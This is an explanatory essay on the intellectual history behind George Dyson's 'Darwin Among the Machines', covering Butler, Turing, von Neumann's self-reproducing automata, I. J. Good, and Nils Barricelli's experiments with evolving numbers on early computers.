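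Butler's later work also helps Dyson answer the objection that programmers change code on purpose. If Butler is right, animals also change on purpose, but very slowly and without knowing it. Dyson places Butler's idea of an intelligence working in whole species between the luck of a blind watchmaker and God's advance plan. He admits that the idea is discredited and relies on Barricelli to revive it in a better form.

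He also tries to defend Lamarck, using a theory of his father's. Freeman Dyson proposed that life began twice, first as simple cells that could reproduce (make a roughly similar copy) and later as molecules that could replicate (make an exact one). Before there were genes, a cell had no separate set of instructions to protect from its experiences, so changes in the parent would pass to the offspring. Lamarck would have been right for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. George Dyson says that this "brings us back to Butler versus Darwin", and also mentions "Lamarckian tendencies among machines". He is right about machines, since an engineer who improves a working model can build the improvement straight into the next one. But the argument about early cells supports only half of Butler's theory, which also required them to want something and remember it. Cells that pass on accidental changes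 still depend on luck.

Dyson also presents Butler as a prophet of networks. In another newspaper letter, signed "Lunaticus" and quoted by Margulis, Butler imagines that the telegraph will let a farmer in the New Zealand back country hear his wool being sold in London and deal with the buyer himself. The farmer will also listen to Handel from a London concert hall, and stand on the banks of the Rakaia river and taste an ice he is buying in an opera house. Dyson comments that Butler "foresaw the evolution" of what became the World Wide Web. The wool sale is a very good guess, but Butler liked this kind of fantasy. In a comic poem of 1864, a speaker who agrees that he must be drunk describes future cricketers bowling from London to Christchurch, with the ball going round the world in ten seconds and spectators watching in mirrors hung between the stars.

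Dyson keeps Butler's alarm mostly as a mood. He says that Butler "had warned" that Darwin's logic applied to machines, and finds a "vaguely foreboding, Butler-ish air" in some of Barricelli's statements. He asks whether Butler's predictions are coming true, but leaves aside what Butler told people to do about them. Dyson sees a partnership where the Erewhonian author saw a parasite. In a passage from the book that Sasaki quotes, he says that whatever makes networks easier for people to operate also makes it easier for networks to operate people, and that people go along with it because the benefits are so attractive. This is the same mechanism as in *Erewhon*, including the rewards, but without the insult about grovelling.

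Most people who come across the 1863 letter by itself read it differently. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, a newsletter post with the full text, compares Butler with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, and says that the successors Butler expected were "hostile creatures". But Butler calls their rule "beneficent" and expects them to treat us kindly. An Ars Technica article that Slashdot excerpted as *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* is more careful. It says that the letter may be the first published argument for stopping technological progress to keep machines from dominating humanity, which is a reasonable literal reading. The article adds that Butler later publicly embraced his position, but he acknowledged only that he had written the letter. He said that he left its line of thought "at once" for the view that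 machines are limbs.

Writing as Cellarius, Butler describes people improving machines step by step, for good reasons, until they can no longer do without them. That is worth worrying about even though Butler later dropped the argument, and whether or not he meant it seriously. But Cellarius also expects machines to treat people as well as people treat their horses and dogs, so anyone who adopts his conclusion has to explain what is wrong with being well looked after.

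## What part do Turing and von Neumann play in the story?

In Dyson's story, Turing and von Neumann fill two gaps left by Hobbes and Butler. Hobbes called reasoning a kind of adding but never described how matter could add, and Butler's steam engines could not yet reproduce themselves. Turing described a machine that can carry out any computation, and von Neumann described one that can build a copy of itself. Both men also thought about evolution. Turing saw it as a model for making a machine intelligent, and von Neumann wanted to know how complicated things can come from simpler ones.

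### The universal machine

The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. In "On Computable Numbers" (1936), Turing showed that no such procedure exists. To do this, he first had to define what a mechanical procedure is.

His answer was an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape ruled into squares, each blank or marked. The machine deals with one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and each kind of square, a table specifies whether to write or erase a mark, which way to move, and which state to enter. With the table below, the machine adds two numbers. To add 3 and 2, somebody writes three marks, a blank and two marks, and starts the machine in state 1 on the leftmost mark.

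| State | If the square is marked | If the square is blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | move right, stay in state 1 | write a mark, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | move right, stay in state 2 | move left, go to state 3 |
| 3 | erase the mark and stop | (never happens) |

To add three and two, written as rows of marks with a gap between them, a Turing machine moves along the three marks, fills the gap, continues to the end, steps back and erases the last mark, which leaves five. These steps give a mechanism for what Hobbes called reckoning.

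Any such table is a finite list, so it can be written in code on a tape. Turing designed a single machine, which he called the universal machine, that reads a coded table and does whatever the machine that table describes would do, looking up each step as it goes. In his Pasadena lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1948) compared the universal machine's ability to that of someone who can read and follow a dictionary and a grammar. He also explained that it can match a machine twice its size and complexity because the extra complexity goes into the description on the tape.

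This matters for machine evolution because it turns a machine's behaviour into a string of symbols, and strings are easy to copy and alter. Turing did not draw that conclusion in 1936, but Dyson does. In *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), in a passage reproduced in *George B Dyson Collected Quotes* (2024), he says that sending structures over long distances takes much more resources than sending sequences. Turing machines are structures that people can write as sequences, so they "are already propagating themselves", locally, at the speed of light.

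Dyson explains the mathematics carefully in the 1997 book, and Goodreads' *Darwin Among the Machines Quotes* includes several of his explanations. One describes how a few clerical rules and the ability to count are enough to build up every computable function. "Patience is substituted for intelligence", he writes. He also says that the universal machine blurred the distinction between intelligence and non-intelligence, just as Barricelli's numbers later blurred the one between living and non-living things. This claim overstates Turing's 1936 paper, which is about the numbers a machine can compute. The paper blurs the distinction only for someone who already thinks that the mind computes, a view Turing argued for later.

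Dyson also quotes a 1947 remark of Turing's that gives the book's thesis more support: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Kurt Gödel and Turing had proved that no machine can answer every mathematical question correctly, and some people took this to show that machines could never think like mathematicians. Turing replied that the theorems don't apply to a machine that is allowed to make mistakes, as mathematicians are. Dyson believes that intelligence comes from accumulated small mistakes, so he can use Turing's point about logic to support his own about evolution.

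### Unorganised machines and the child machine

Turing set out his own ideas about evolution in two later papers. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory near London, Turing (1948) asked how a machine might come to show intelligence without anyone programming it in detail. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, thought little of the report, and it did not appear in print until 1968.

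In the report Turing describes unorganised machines. One kind is a network of simple units, each of which takes its two inputs from other units picked at random. At every tick of a clock, a unit outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. The network does nothing useful at first. Turing then added switches to the connections, so that a trainer could open some routes and close others, and he claimed that with enough units such a network could learn to do any job, including that of a universal machine. He thought the cortex of a human baby was probably an unorganised machine too. Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain* gives a good reason to agree with him, which is that DNA cannot store enough information to fix the position and wiring of every neuron.

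Turing's other kind of unorganised machine learns from reward and punishment. Its table starts mostly empty, and when the machine reaches a gap, it fills it at random and carries on. A "pain" signal from the trainer cancels all the trial entries, while a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing trained one, on paper, until it was a universal machine. He doesn't describe the process as evolution, but it has random variation, a test, and a way of keeping what passes.

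Near the end of the report, Turing brings in evolution and argues that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. He lists three kinds. In an intellectual search, a machine or person tries out possible solutions to a problem. A genetical search is for a combination of genes, and the test is survival. Turing says the remarkable success of this search gives some support to the idea that intelligence is also mainly search. In a cultural search, a whole community looks for new techniques. A person who grows up alone develops no intellectual power, he says, and someone who has spent twenty years absorbing the techniques of others may then add a very few discoveries. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming (a method of breeding computer programs by variation and selection) includes the report.

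Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), best known for the test in which a machine tries to pass for a person, also proposed a way to build such a machine. Turing guessed that a program able to pass would take up about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people would need fifty years, provided they never had to throw any work away. He therefore proposed writing a much simpler program, a child machine, and educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right the first time, so the experimenter would have to try one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

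Turing expected his method to be faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can do it more quickly. The experimenter also does not have to wait for random mutations, because someone who can find the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

Turing still wanted some randomness in the learning itself. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (the answer is 81). One could start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random until one works. Working upwards avoids trying a number twice, but may mean going through a long stretch with no solutions. Turing expected learning to have many good solutions, so he thought picking at random was probably better. He pointed out that evolution also searches at random, and has no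 alternative, since it cannot keep track of the gene combinations it has already tried.

Dyson's main claim about Turing, in a passage that Cohen quotes, is that people misread Turing if they think he expected any single, explicitly programmed serial process to capture human intelligence. In Dyson's view, Turing knew how many neurons make a brain and how many brains make a society that can give rise to language and intelligence. The point about society is very close to Turing's cultural search, which is probably the best support Turing offers for Dyson's idea of collective intelligence. The rest is partly right, since Turing did doubt that anyone would write out an adult mind by hand. But he expected a single computer, running one instruction after another, to hold the child machine, and he proposed to simulate his random networks on the same sort of computer. He wanted a program that learns,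 and he didn't think it had to be spread over many machines.

The child machine is also a problem for Dyson. The judgment of a person who knows what he wants and can see what went wrong takes the place of natural selection. Turing lists this as an advantage, but it is the difference between software and living things that weakens Dyson's case for software evolution. None of the thirty passages shown on Goodreads mentions the child machine or the unorganised machines. Cohen was also surprised that a book with so much Turing in it hardly mentions the Turing test. The test is about one machine talking to one person, and Dyson was interested in something larger.

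His interest has since moved to another of Turing's machines. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, a talk to scientists and writers, Dyson (2019) complained that nobody reads past the 1936 paper to Turing's thesis, published in 1939, which contains the "oracle machine". Dyson calls this a non-deterministic computer and says that Turing had already seen that deterministic machines were not so interesting. An oracle machine is an ordinary Turing machine that can be given the answer to a question no machine can work out. Dyson's description is loose, because the machine's steps follow from its table and the answers it gets, and nothing in it happens by chance.

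### The self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann took up the other half of the problem in his 1948 lecture. People tend to assume, he said, that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. If machine A builds machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, plus equipment for carrying out the description, so complexity should fall with every generation. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex.

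Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which machine parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. Taylor and Dorin explain why the choice of parts matters in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines. If the parts are too elaborate, the problem of self-reproduction disappears by definition, and if they are too small, the designer gets lost in questions unrelated to reproduction.

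The self-reproducing automaton has a constructor, a copier and a controller, together with an instruction, which is a string of parts that works like a marked tape. The constructor can build any machine from its description. The copier can duplicate any instruction and does nothing else. The controller runs them in order:

1. The constructor follows the instruction and builds the machine it describes out of the floating parts.
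2. The copier makes a second copy of the instruction, without acting on it.
3. The controller puts the copy into the new machine and turns it loose.

If the instruction describes a constructor, a copier and a controller, the new machine is the same as the old one. It also has its own copy of the instruction, so it can build another. Von Neumann pointed out that this is not circular, because the instruction describes the machine without the instruction in it, so someone can design the machine first and write the description afterwards.

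The automaton therefore uses the same instruction twice, once as orders to follow and once as something to copy. If the constructor had to build the offspring's instruction as well, the instruction would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. A sentence shows how copying gets round this:

*Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

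Anyone who obeys this instruction will end up with the same sentence. The first copy of the words becomes a new command, and the second becomes a new description for the next person to use. A reader who instead tried to carry out the quoted words would have nothing to write, because they call for writing the following words and no words follow. The sentence reproduces only because the reader copies the quoted part without interpreting it.

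Von Neumann noted that his instruction does roughly the job of a gene, and that the copier does what a cell does when it duplicates its genetic material. He said this five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Cells do use DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it to pass on. The biologist Sydney Brenner, who explains the automaton in an interview for Web of Stories, thinks von Neumann got right what the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had got wrong. Schrödinger had called chromosomes "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". Brenner objected, in a passage quoted in Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, that a chromosome holds only the description of the builder, and something else has to do the building. Von Neumann cautioned that a real gene probably contains only general cues, not a full description of the organism.

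### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann wanted machines that could pass on changes, not just copy themselves in the trivial way a growing crystal does. A random change to the part of the instruction that describes the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. But the instruction can also describe an extra machine, which von Neumann called F, that plays no part in reproduction. The parent then makes an F as a by-product of reproducing. A change to the F part of the instruction does not harm reproduction, and every later generation will make the altered F.

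This allows complexity to increase. The constructor doesn't need to be as complicated as what it builds, because the extra complexity is in the instruction. The same constructor, copier and controller can therefore serve a line of machines with increasingly long instructions and elaborate by-products. Taylor and Dorin quote Freeman Dyson, who wrote in 1979 that evolution does not have to redesign the basic machinery of the cell, only modify and extend the genetic instructions. He thought that everything learned since 1948 tended to confirm von Neumann's view.

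In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann says that below a "minimum level" of complication, machines can only produce simpler machines, and that at this level they can begin to reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities". He made a stronger claim the following year in lectures at the University of Illinois, using terms associated with the atomic bomb, which he had helped to design. In a passage quoted by lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, he says that above a "critical size", the building of machines by machines can, "if properly arranged", become "explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and more capable than itself.

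Von Neumann never gave a general figure for the threshold, and his argument shows that growth in complexity is possible, not that it will happen. Its only source of longer and better instructions is chance alteration, and it doesn't explain what will select the good ones. Taylor and Dorin add that the design leaves out fuel and has no means of repair, so almost any damage would stop it. Von Neumann also left aside how the first such machine could arise. He called the existence of living things "a miracle of the first magnitude", and said that reproduction lessens the miracle only because one lucky accident is then enough to produce many organisms.

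Dyson values von Neumann for becoming interested in machine reproduction, which suits a book about evolution. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he writes that Turing was outspoken about whether machines could think and von Neumann was reticent, and that after building one computer von Neumann cared less about whether machines could learn to think than whether they "could learn to reproduce". Dyson also approves of the reticence. He describes the computers of 1997 as still "rats running two-dimensional mazes", far below the foundations of mind. Von Neumann had put numbers on this gap in his Illinois lectures, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The largest computer then had about 20,000 vacuum tubes and the brain some ten billion neurons, so the step from that machine to the brain was bigger than the step from a single tube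 to the machine. One large chip now has more transistors than a brain has neurons, so the gap has closed, at least in the number of parts.

Dyson takes another idea from the 1948 lecture, about the limits of description. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealised neurons can do anything that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann accepted the proof but doubted that it helped much with the brain. Describing how to recognise a triangle is easy, but it is much harder to cover triangles with curved sides, gaps, or only shading to suggest them, and nobody knows how many volumes it would take to describe visual likeness in general. The simplest description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. Dyson applies this idea to complex networks in general, and it is the most respectable source for his view that a global intelligence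 could exist without our being able to understand it. But von Neumann offered it only as a possibility, and even if some things are impossible to describe briefly, that is no reason to think that a particular network is intelligent.

### I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

Readers who know AI risk writing may next expect I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He had already made the argument in 1959, when, according to lukeprog, he wrote that the outcome could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

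Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine seems to have no important place in Dyson's book. It does not appear in the long excerpts that Dyson published in 1997 or in the passages on Goodreads, and neither Mateosian nor Cohen mentions it. Suber names twenty of the people in the book, including obscure ones such as Alfred Smee and Allan Marquand, but not Good. Dyson may still mention Good in passing, most likely in the pages on wartime codebreaking. According to *George B Dyson Collected Quotes*, he does name Good fifteen years later in *Turing's Cathedral*, together with Turing, when he says that random search can be more efficient than non-random search.

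The omission would make sense, because Good imagined one machine that outdoes every human being by itself, and Dyson was not interested in stand-alone minds. Von Neumann fits the book much better, although lukeprog thinks he "came very close" to Good's idea in 1949. Both men describe machines that make better machines, but Good's explosion requires the machines to get better at building with each generation, and each round to be quicker than the last. Von Neumann's constructor does not get better at constructing, and nothing in his argument makes the rounds quicker.

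### The Institute's computer

Von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study began planning its computer in 1946 and had it running in 1951. Its memory consisted of forty Williams tubes, cathode-ray tubes like those in old televisions. Each tube held 1,024 bits as charged spots on its face, for a total of 40,960 bits, or about five kilobytes. The spots faded in a fraction of a second, so the machine had to keep reading and rewriting them. In the Wake Forest talk, Dyson said that a magnetic field or somebody walking into the room could disturb them. He wrote in Make that the memory cost roughly $100,000 in 1947 dollars, and that the same amount of memory cost a hundredth of a cent by 2009.

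The machine had no operating system or programming languages, so programmers had to give the memory address for every instruction. For its first big job, in the summer of 1951, scientists from Los Alamos ran a hydrogen bomb calculation day and night for about sixty days. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer, recalled only about half a dozen errors in that time. Dyson quotes him as saying, "So it had come alive". In the Wake Forest talk, however, Dyson said that the machine worked about a third of the time at first and about three-quarters of the time later. Bigelow was remembering his own machine many years afterwards, so the lower figures are probably safer.

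Dyson has called this computer the "big bang of the computer universe" and said that its five kilobytes "spawned the digital universe". He also describes machines in biological terms, drawing on his father's theory that life began twice, once with metabolism and once with replication. He treats hardware as an "electronic metabolism" and the code that spreads through it as the part that replicates, and he traces both back at least to the Institute's computer.

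In the talk, Dyson wrongly called the Institute's computer "the very first machine". A small prototype at Manchester, where the Williams tube was invented, had run a program from its own memory in June 1948. Turing soon joined the Manchester group, and Dyson describes in the book how he could read numbers straight off the glowing screen. The Institute's computer has a better claim to being an ancestor of later machines. Von Neumann's group circulated its plans, and Los Alamos, the RAND Corporation, the University of Illinois and others built their own versions. No two were quite the same, so in the Dysons' terms the machine reproduced but did not replicate. It reproduced through a written description, although people had to build the copies.

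Von Neumann's own automaton never ran on the Institute's computer. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had suggested that he replace the floating parts with a grid of cells, each of which changes according to the state of its neighbours. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, dates the first public account of this version to lectures at Princeton in early March 1953. Taylor and Dorin put the size of the automaton and its instructions at about 200,000 cells. Each cell can be in any of 29 states, which takes five bits to record, so one automaton would have needed about a million bits, some twenty-four times the memory of the Institute's computer. Nobody ran a version on any computer until 1995. The first things to reproduce in the Institute's computer were much smaller, and Barricelli was already running them when von Neumann gave his lectures.

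## What did Nils Barricelli do, and why does the book revive him?

Barricelli came to the Institute for Advanced Study in early 1953 to find out whether numbers in a computer's memory could evolve. Dyson put him at the centre of the excerpts he published in 1997 because he thought the work had never received the recognition it deserved. Barricelli is also important to the book because Butler had imagined machines that evolve, and von Neumann had worked out how a machine could pass on changes to its offspring, but neither had watched it happen.

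Barricelli, born in Rome in 1912, settled in Norway in 1936 and taught at the University of Oslo. Galloway writes in *Creative Evolution*, an essay for the magazine Cabinet, that Barricelli submitted a five-hundred-page doctoral dissertation and gave up the degree when the committee asked him to cut it to fifty pages. Later in life he tried to overturn Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and he kept using punched cards long after his colleagues had stopped. Dyson quotes Simen Gaure as saying that Barricelli "balanced on a thin line between being truly original and being a crank."

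### Why test evolution with numbers?

The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky named the theory of symbiogenesis in 1909. He thought that complex cells arose when one kind of simple organism settled permanently inside another. Most Western biologists ignored him, and the American Edmund Wilson called the idea "an entertaining fantasy". Biologists now agree that he was partly right. The parts of a cell that release energy (mitochondria) and capture sunlight (chloroplasts) descend from bacteria that once lived on their own.

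In his version, first published in 1947, Barricelli proposed that genes were once independent, virus-like organisms. His best evidence was that some viruses insert themselves into the genetic material of a bacterium, which then passes them on to its offspring. In such cases the only way to tell a virus from a gene may be that the virus can still infect another cell. His claim is bolder than the one about mitochondria, and the success of that one does not confirm it.

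Barricelli thought Darwin's theory needed symbiogenesis, the idea that genes began as independent organisms and later joined together. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he argues that selection can do very little with a single gene, because most genes come in only two or three variants and selection can only pick the best of them. But *n* genes with two variants each can join to form 2ⁿ different organisms, which gives selection far more to choose from. Ten genes give 1,024 combinations, and a thousand give a number with 302 digits. He thought the theory also explained sex. If genes began as independent organisms that could move between hosts, sexual reproduction is a more orderly form of something they could always do.

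Barricelli's argument about variants is weaker than he believed. The two or three variants a biologist finds are only the ones in circulation at the time. A gene is a long string of DNA, so the number of possible variants is enormous, and copying errors can also make it longer. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton can get more complex in the same way, through longer instructions, without any merger. So symbiosis is one source of complexity, but Barricelli had not shown that it was necessary.

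Barricelli had a better reason for using numbers. Someone who watches bacteria evolve can never quite rule out other causes, such as the inheritance of acquired traits, whereas an experimenter working with numbers sets every cause. He is an odd successor to Butler, since he wanted a test that excluded anything like habit or memory.

### The rules, and a worked example

Barricelli's universe was a row of 512 cells with its ends joined to make a ring. Each cell was either empty or held a number, which took up eight bits, so one generation filled about a tenth of the Institute computer's memory. He chose the starting numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. The computer then worked out each new generation from the last. He called the numbers genes and the rules "norms". In the 1962 paper the basic rules are these:

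1. A number *n* moves *n* cells to the right in the next generation, or to the left if it is negative.
2. If the cell it moves to held a different number *m* in the current generation, a second copy of *n* goes *m* cells from where *n* started. If that cell also held a different number, the rule applies again.
3. If copies of two different numbers land in the same cell, the cell stays empty. If the copies are identical, one remains.

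Under these rules a number on its own moves around the ring forever and never multiplies, because only the presence of a different number triggers a second copy. A 1 next to a −1 does much better. On a ring of eight cells they develop as follows:

| Generation | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 1 | −1 | | | |
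| 1 | | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | | |
| 2 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the first step, the 1 in cell 4 moves to cell 5. Because that cell held −1, a second copy of the 1 goes one cell to the left of its start, to cell 3. The −1 in cell 5 moves to cell 4. Because that cell held 1, a second copy of the −1 goes one cell to the right of its start, to cell 6. There are now two pairs. In the next step some copies land in the same cell, but they are identical, and there are three pairs. By generation 3 the ring is full, and it then alternates between two arrangements forever.

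Larger patterns also reproduce. In one of Barricelli's examples, a jumble of 5s, 1s and −3s settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern of eight cells: 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. If a single copy starts on a large empty ring, after one generation there is a complete copy and the first half of another. After two generations there are two complete copies and two numbers of a third. Barricelli wrote the rules but did not design the pattern. He called such patterns symbioorganisms, and they are the numerical organisms of Dyson's book.

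No new numbers can appear under the third rule, so Barricelli also tried rules that turned some collisions into mutations. One applied when the cell directly above the collision had been empty in the previous generation. The computer measured the distance between the nearest numbers on either side of that empty cell and put the result in the collision cell, with a plus sign if the two numbers had the same sign and a minus sign if not. In his illustration, a 3 and a −4 collide, the nearest numbers are five cells apart and both positive, and the result is a 5. The neighbouring numbers determine these mutations exactly, but Barricelli had also tried random mutations and got similar results.

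### What the numbers did

He began a small demonstration by tossing two coins for each cell to decide whether it would be 1, −1 or empty. Several kinds of numerical organism formed within a hundred generations, including the pair in the table. Another was a parasite. On its own it lost its numbers one by one until none were left, but next to the pair it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed its host.

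Barricelli also tested whether his patterns could repair themselves. He randomly deleted a large share of the numbers in five neighbouring copies of one pattern. Together, the five restored the pattern within a few generations, though none could have done so alone. He also found something like sex. When the pattern 9, −11, 1, −7 met the pattern 5, −11, 1, −3, they produced 5, −11, 1, −7, which has its first number from the second parent and its last from the first.

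Barricelli ran the long experiments on the Institute's computer in 1953, 1954 and 1956. Dyson found an entry in the engineers' logbook for April 1953 that reads "Dr. Barricelli claims machine is wrong; code is right." Parasites were an early problem. Some were single numbers that multiplied faster than any complicated pattern could, and they brought evolution to a halt. Barricelli removed their advantage by changing the rules so that they could reproduce only once per generation.

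Uniformity was harder to deal with. Within a few hundred generations one simple pattern would take over the whole ring, as the pair does on the ring of eight. Different numbers then no longer collided, so mutations stopped and nothing could change. New mutation rules often led to a different pattern taking over, and sometimes made things worse. A parasite would kill its host and then die out, leaving a ring of disorganised remains in which any new pattern quickly perished.

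Barricelli's remedy was to use different mutation rules in different stretches of the ring and to run several rings in parallel with slightly different reproduction rules. Every 200 or 500 generations, the computer swapped 50 to 100 neighbouring numbers between two rings. With these changes, evolution continued for more than 5,000 generations. In the 1956 run, the repeating unit of the leading pattern grew to 72 numbers by about generation 1,800. When Barricelli later put the generation-1,800 and generation-5,000 versions of this pattern in the same ring, the newer one took over completely within 27 generations. This is good evidence that the patterns had adapted to their surroundings, not just changed.

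He also concluded that crossing mattered more than mutation. Mutations were much more frequent, but most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing. His explanation was that a well-adapted pattern often gets worse if any one of its numbers changes, and gets better only if two or more change together. Crossing can bring in several tested numbers at once. (It cannot do without mutation, though, because something has to produce the differences that it combines.)

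These results have three limits that are easy to miss in Dyson's account. The growth in complexity slowed sharply after generation 1,800. Barricelli admitted that he did not really understand why his remedies worked, and said that later attempts usually failed unless he used exactly the same combination of rules. The most striking merger in the run also did not last. Two species joined into a composite whose numbers came alternately from each. The composite competed for a long time with one of those two species, which was simpler than the composite and had wiped it out by generation 5,000.

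Barricelli overstated his result when he wrote that his test of the symbiogenesis theory had given "an unequivocal, positive answer". His rules let a number multiply only in the presence of a different number, so it is no surprise that partnerships formed. The interesting results are the parasites, the repairs and the crossing, which he had not written into the rules. They show that simple copying rules can produce behaviour that people had thought peculiar to living things. They cannot show that life on Earth began this way, let alone support his further view that symbiogenesis has probably occurred on every planet with suitable chemistry.

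### Learning to play Tac-Tix

The numbers in these experiments did nothing except reproduce. Barricelli thought that this limited them, and that genes needed "toy bricks to play with" to develop anything like a body. In 1959 he began to give them a game, Tac-Tix, invented by the Danish designer Piet Hein. It starts with counters on a square board, six by six in this case. Two players take turns removing one or more adjoining counters from a row or column, and whoever takes the last counter loses.

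Barricelli wrote a program for the IBM 704 computer that interpreted the numbers in an organism as instructions for playing the game Tac-Tix. According to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026), when two organisms competed for the same place, they played for it, and the winner reproduced. The runs took place at New York University in 1959 and at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1960. Over 2,300 generations the quality of play improved by a small but significant amount. A parasite appeared here too. It never learned to play at all well and relied on its hosts to win its games.

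Barricelli rated quality of play on a scale where 1 was the standard of a complete beginner in their first few games. He estimated that the organisms would need about 10,000 generations, or 80 hours on the IBM 704, to exceed 1. In 1963, on the much larger Atlas computer at Manchester, they briefly reached that level but never exceeded it. He blamed the limits he had to set on their instructions and computing time.

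After four years of work, the organisms could briefly play about as well as someone who had just learned the rules. The method was more important than the players, and Ashford and colleagues think this was probably the first experiment in evolutionary computation, which means using variation and selection to solve problems on a computer. That claim is open to dispute, because in 1958 R. M. Friedberg of IBM had published attempts to improve programs by random changes, but Barricelli was certainly among the first.

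Dyson mistakenly told his Wake Forest audience that Barricelli's organisms played chess. The mistake is understandable because, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Nils Barricelli*, Barricelli considered testing evolutionary theories with a chess program and entered one called Freedom in the first World Computer Chess Championship in 1974.

### How Dyson uses the experiments

Dyson quotes Barricelli at length and mostly fairly, but he changes the meaning of two important passages. He describes how robust patterns evolved on the Institute's computer, then quotes Barricelli as announcing that he has created numbers able to reproduce and mutate, so that the conditions for Darwinian evolution seem to be present. In the 1962 paper, this passage is about a much simpler example, in which numbers multiply without needing partners. Barricelli included the example to show that this kind of Darwinian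 evolution is not enough to produce complexity. In the next section he writes that such numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers", and that the missing ingredient is symbiosis.

Dyson also quotes this second passage. In 2000 he read an earlier version aloud, calling it Barricelli's "moment of desperation", and said Barricelli later learned that numbers have to do something in order to evolve. Barricelli did come to think that his organisms needed something to do, but he wrote the passage to introduce his theory, not out of despair.

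Barricelli was also more careful than Dyson about whether his organisms were alive. He opened the 1962 paper by saying that they were not, in the usual sense of the word, and that terms such as "symbiosis" stood for mathematical concepts. A programmer, akkartik (2024), has restated the rules without biological terms, as elements that move round a ring at constant speeds, which makes it easier to see how much of the excitement comes from the vocabulary. Galloway overstates Barricelli's view when he writes that in Barricelli's mind they were "true organisms". Barricelli held that his organisms were not models of anything, that nobody had defined "living" well enough to settle whether they were alive, and that it made more sense to ask whether living things were symbioorganisms.

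Dyson applies symbiogenesis to software. He compares it to writing, since a sentence is easier to make from words than from letters, and a book is easier to make from chapters than from words. In his account, programs grew the same way, with subroutines playing the part of words. He also compares software to the Tac-Tix players. To save memory, Barricelli's program built each organism's playing instructions only when they were needed for a game and deleted them afterwards, much as computers load, run and clear away software. In the 2000 talk, Dyson added that the useful thing a program does is its equivalent of a body. The code for spreadsheets, for example, spread because people wanted spreadsheets.

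Dyson next brings in his father's theory that life began twice. Freeman Dyson's main evidence was that every organism has two parts that work quite differently. Proteins run the cell's chemistry, or metabolism, and nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) carry its instructions. He compared them to hardware and software, and took this difference as a sign that they had separate origins. He suggested that the first replicating molecules may have been parasites inside cells that already had a metabolism.

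A rough calculation shows the appeal of this. Suppose that a working metabolism and a replicating molecule each have a one-in-a-million chance of arising in any trial. If life needs both in the same trial, it will take about a trillion trials. If the metabolism can arise first and survive until a replicating molecule appears, it will take about two million. This works only if the metabolism can last without the replicating molecule, which is why Freeman Dyson spent years on a mathematical model of populations of molecules that organise themselves without genes.

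George Dyson says that hardware and code are developing "just as the dual-origin hypothesis predicts". But the hypothesis is about two accidents far apart in time, whereas modern computers began with one group at the Institute planning the machine and its instructions together. Dyson mentions that the group had worked out the instructions before the machine existed, which reverses the order in his father's hypothesis. The comparison is still a useful way to describe hardware and software, but the history of computing does nothing to confirm it.

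### Do programs reproduce?

Dyson answers the obvious objection, that people write and copy programs, by saying that a program corresponds to a strand of DNA and not to a whole organism. Barricelli's experiments help show why this reply is better than it may seem. The numbers in his ring did not copy themselves either. A separate program read each one, worked out where the copies should go, and put them there. The Chessprogramming wiki reproduces a version of that program, about a dozen lines long, by Alex Bell, a programmer who worked with Barricelli on chess. If Barricelli's patterns count as reproducing, then so does a spreadsheet that millions of people copy.

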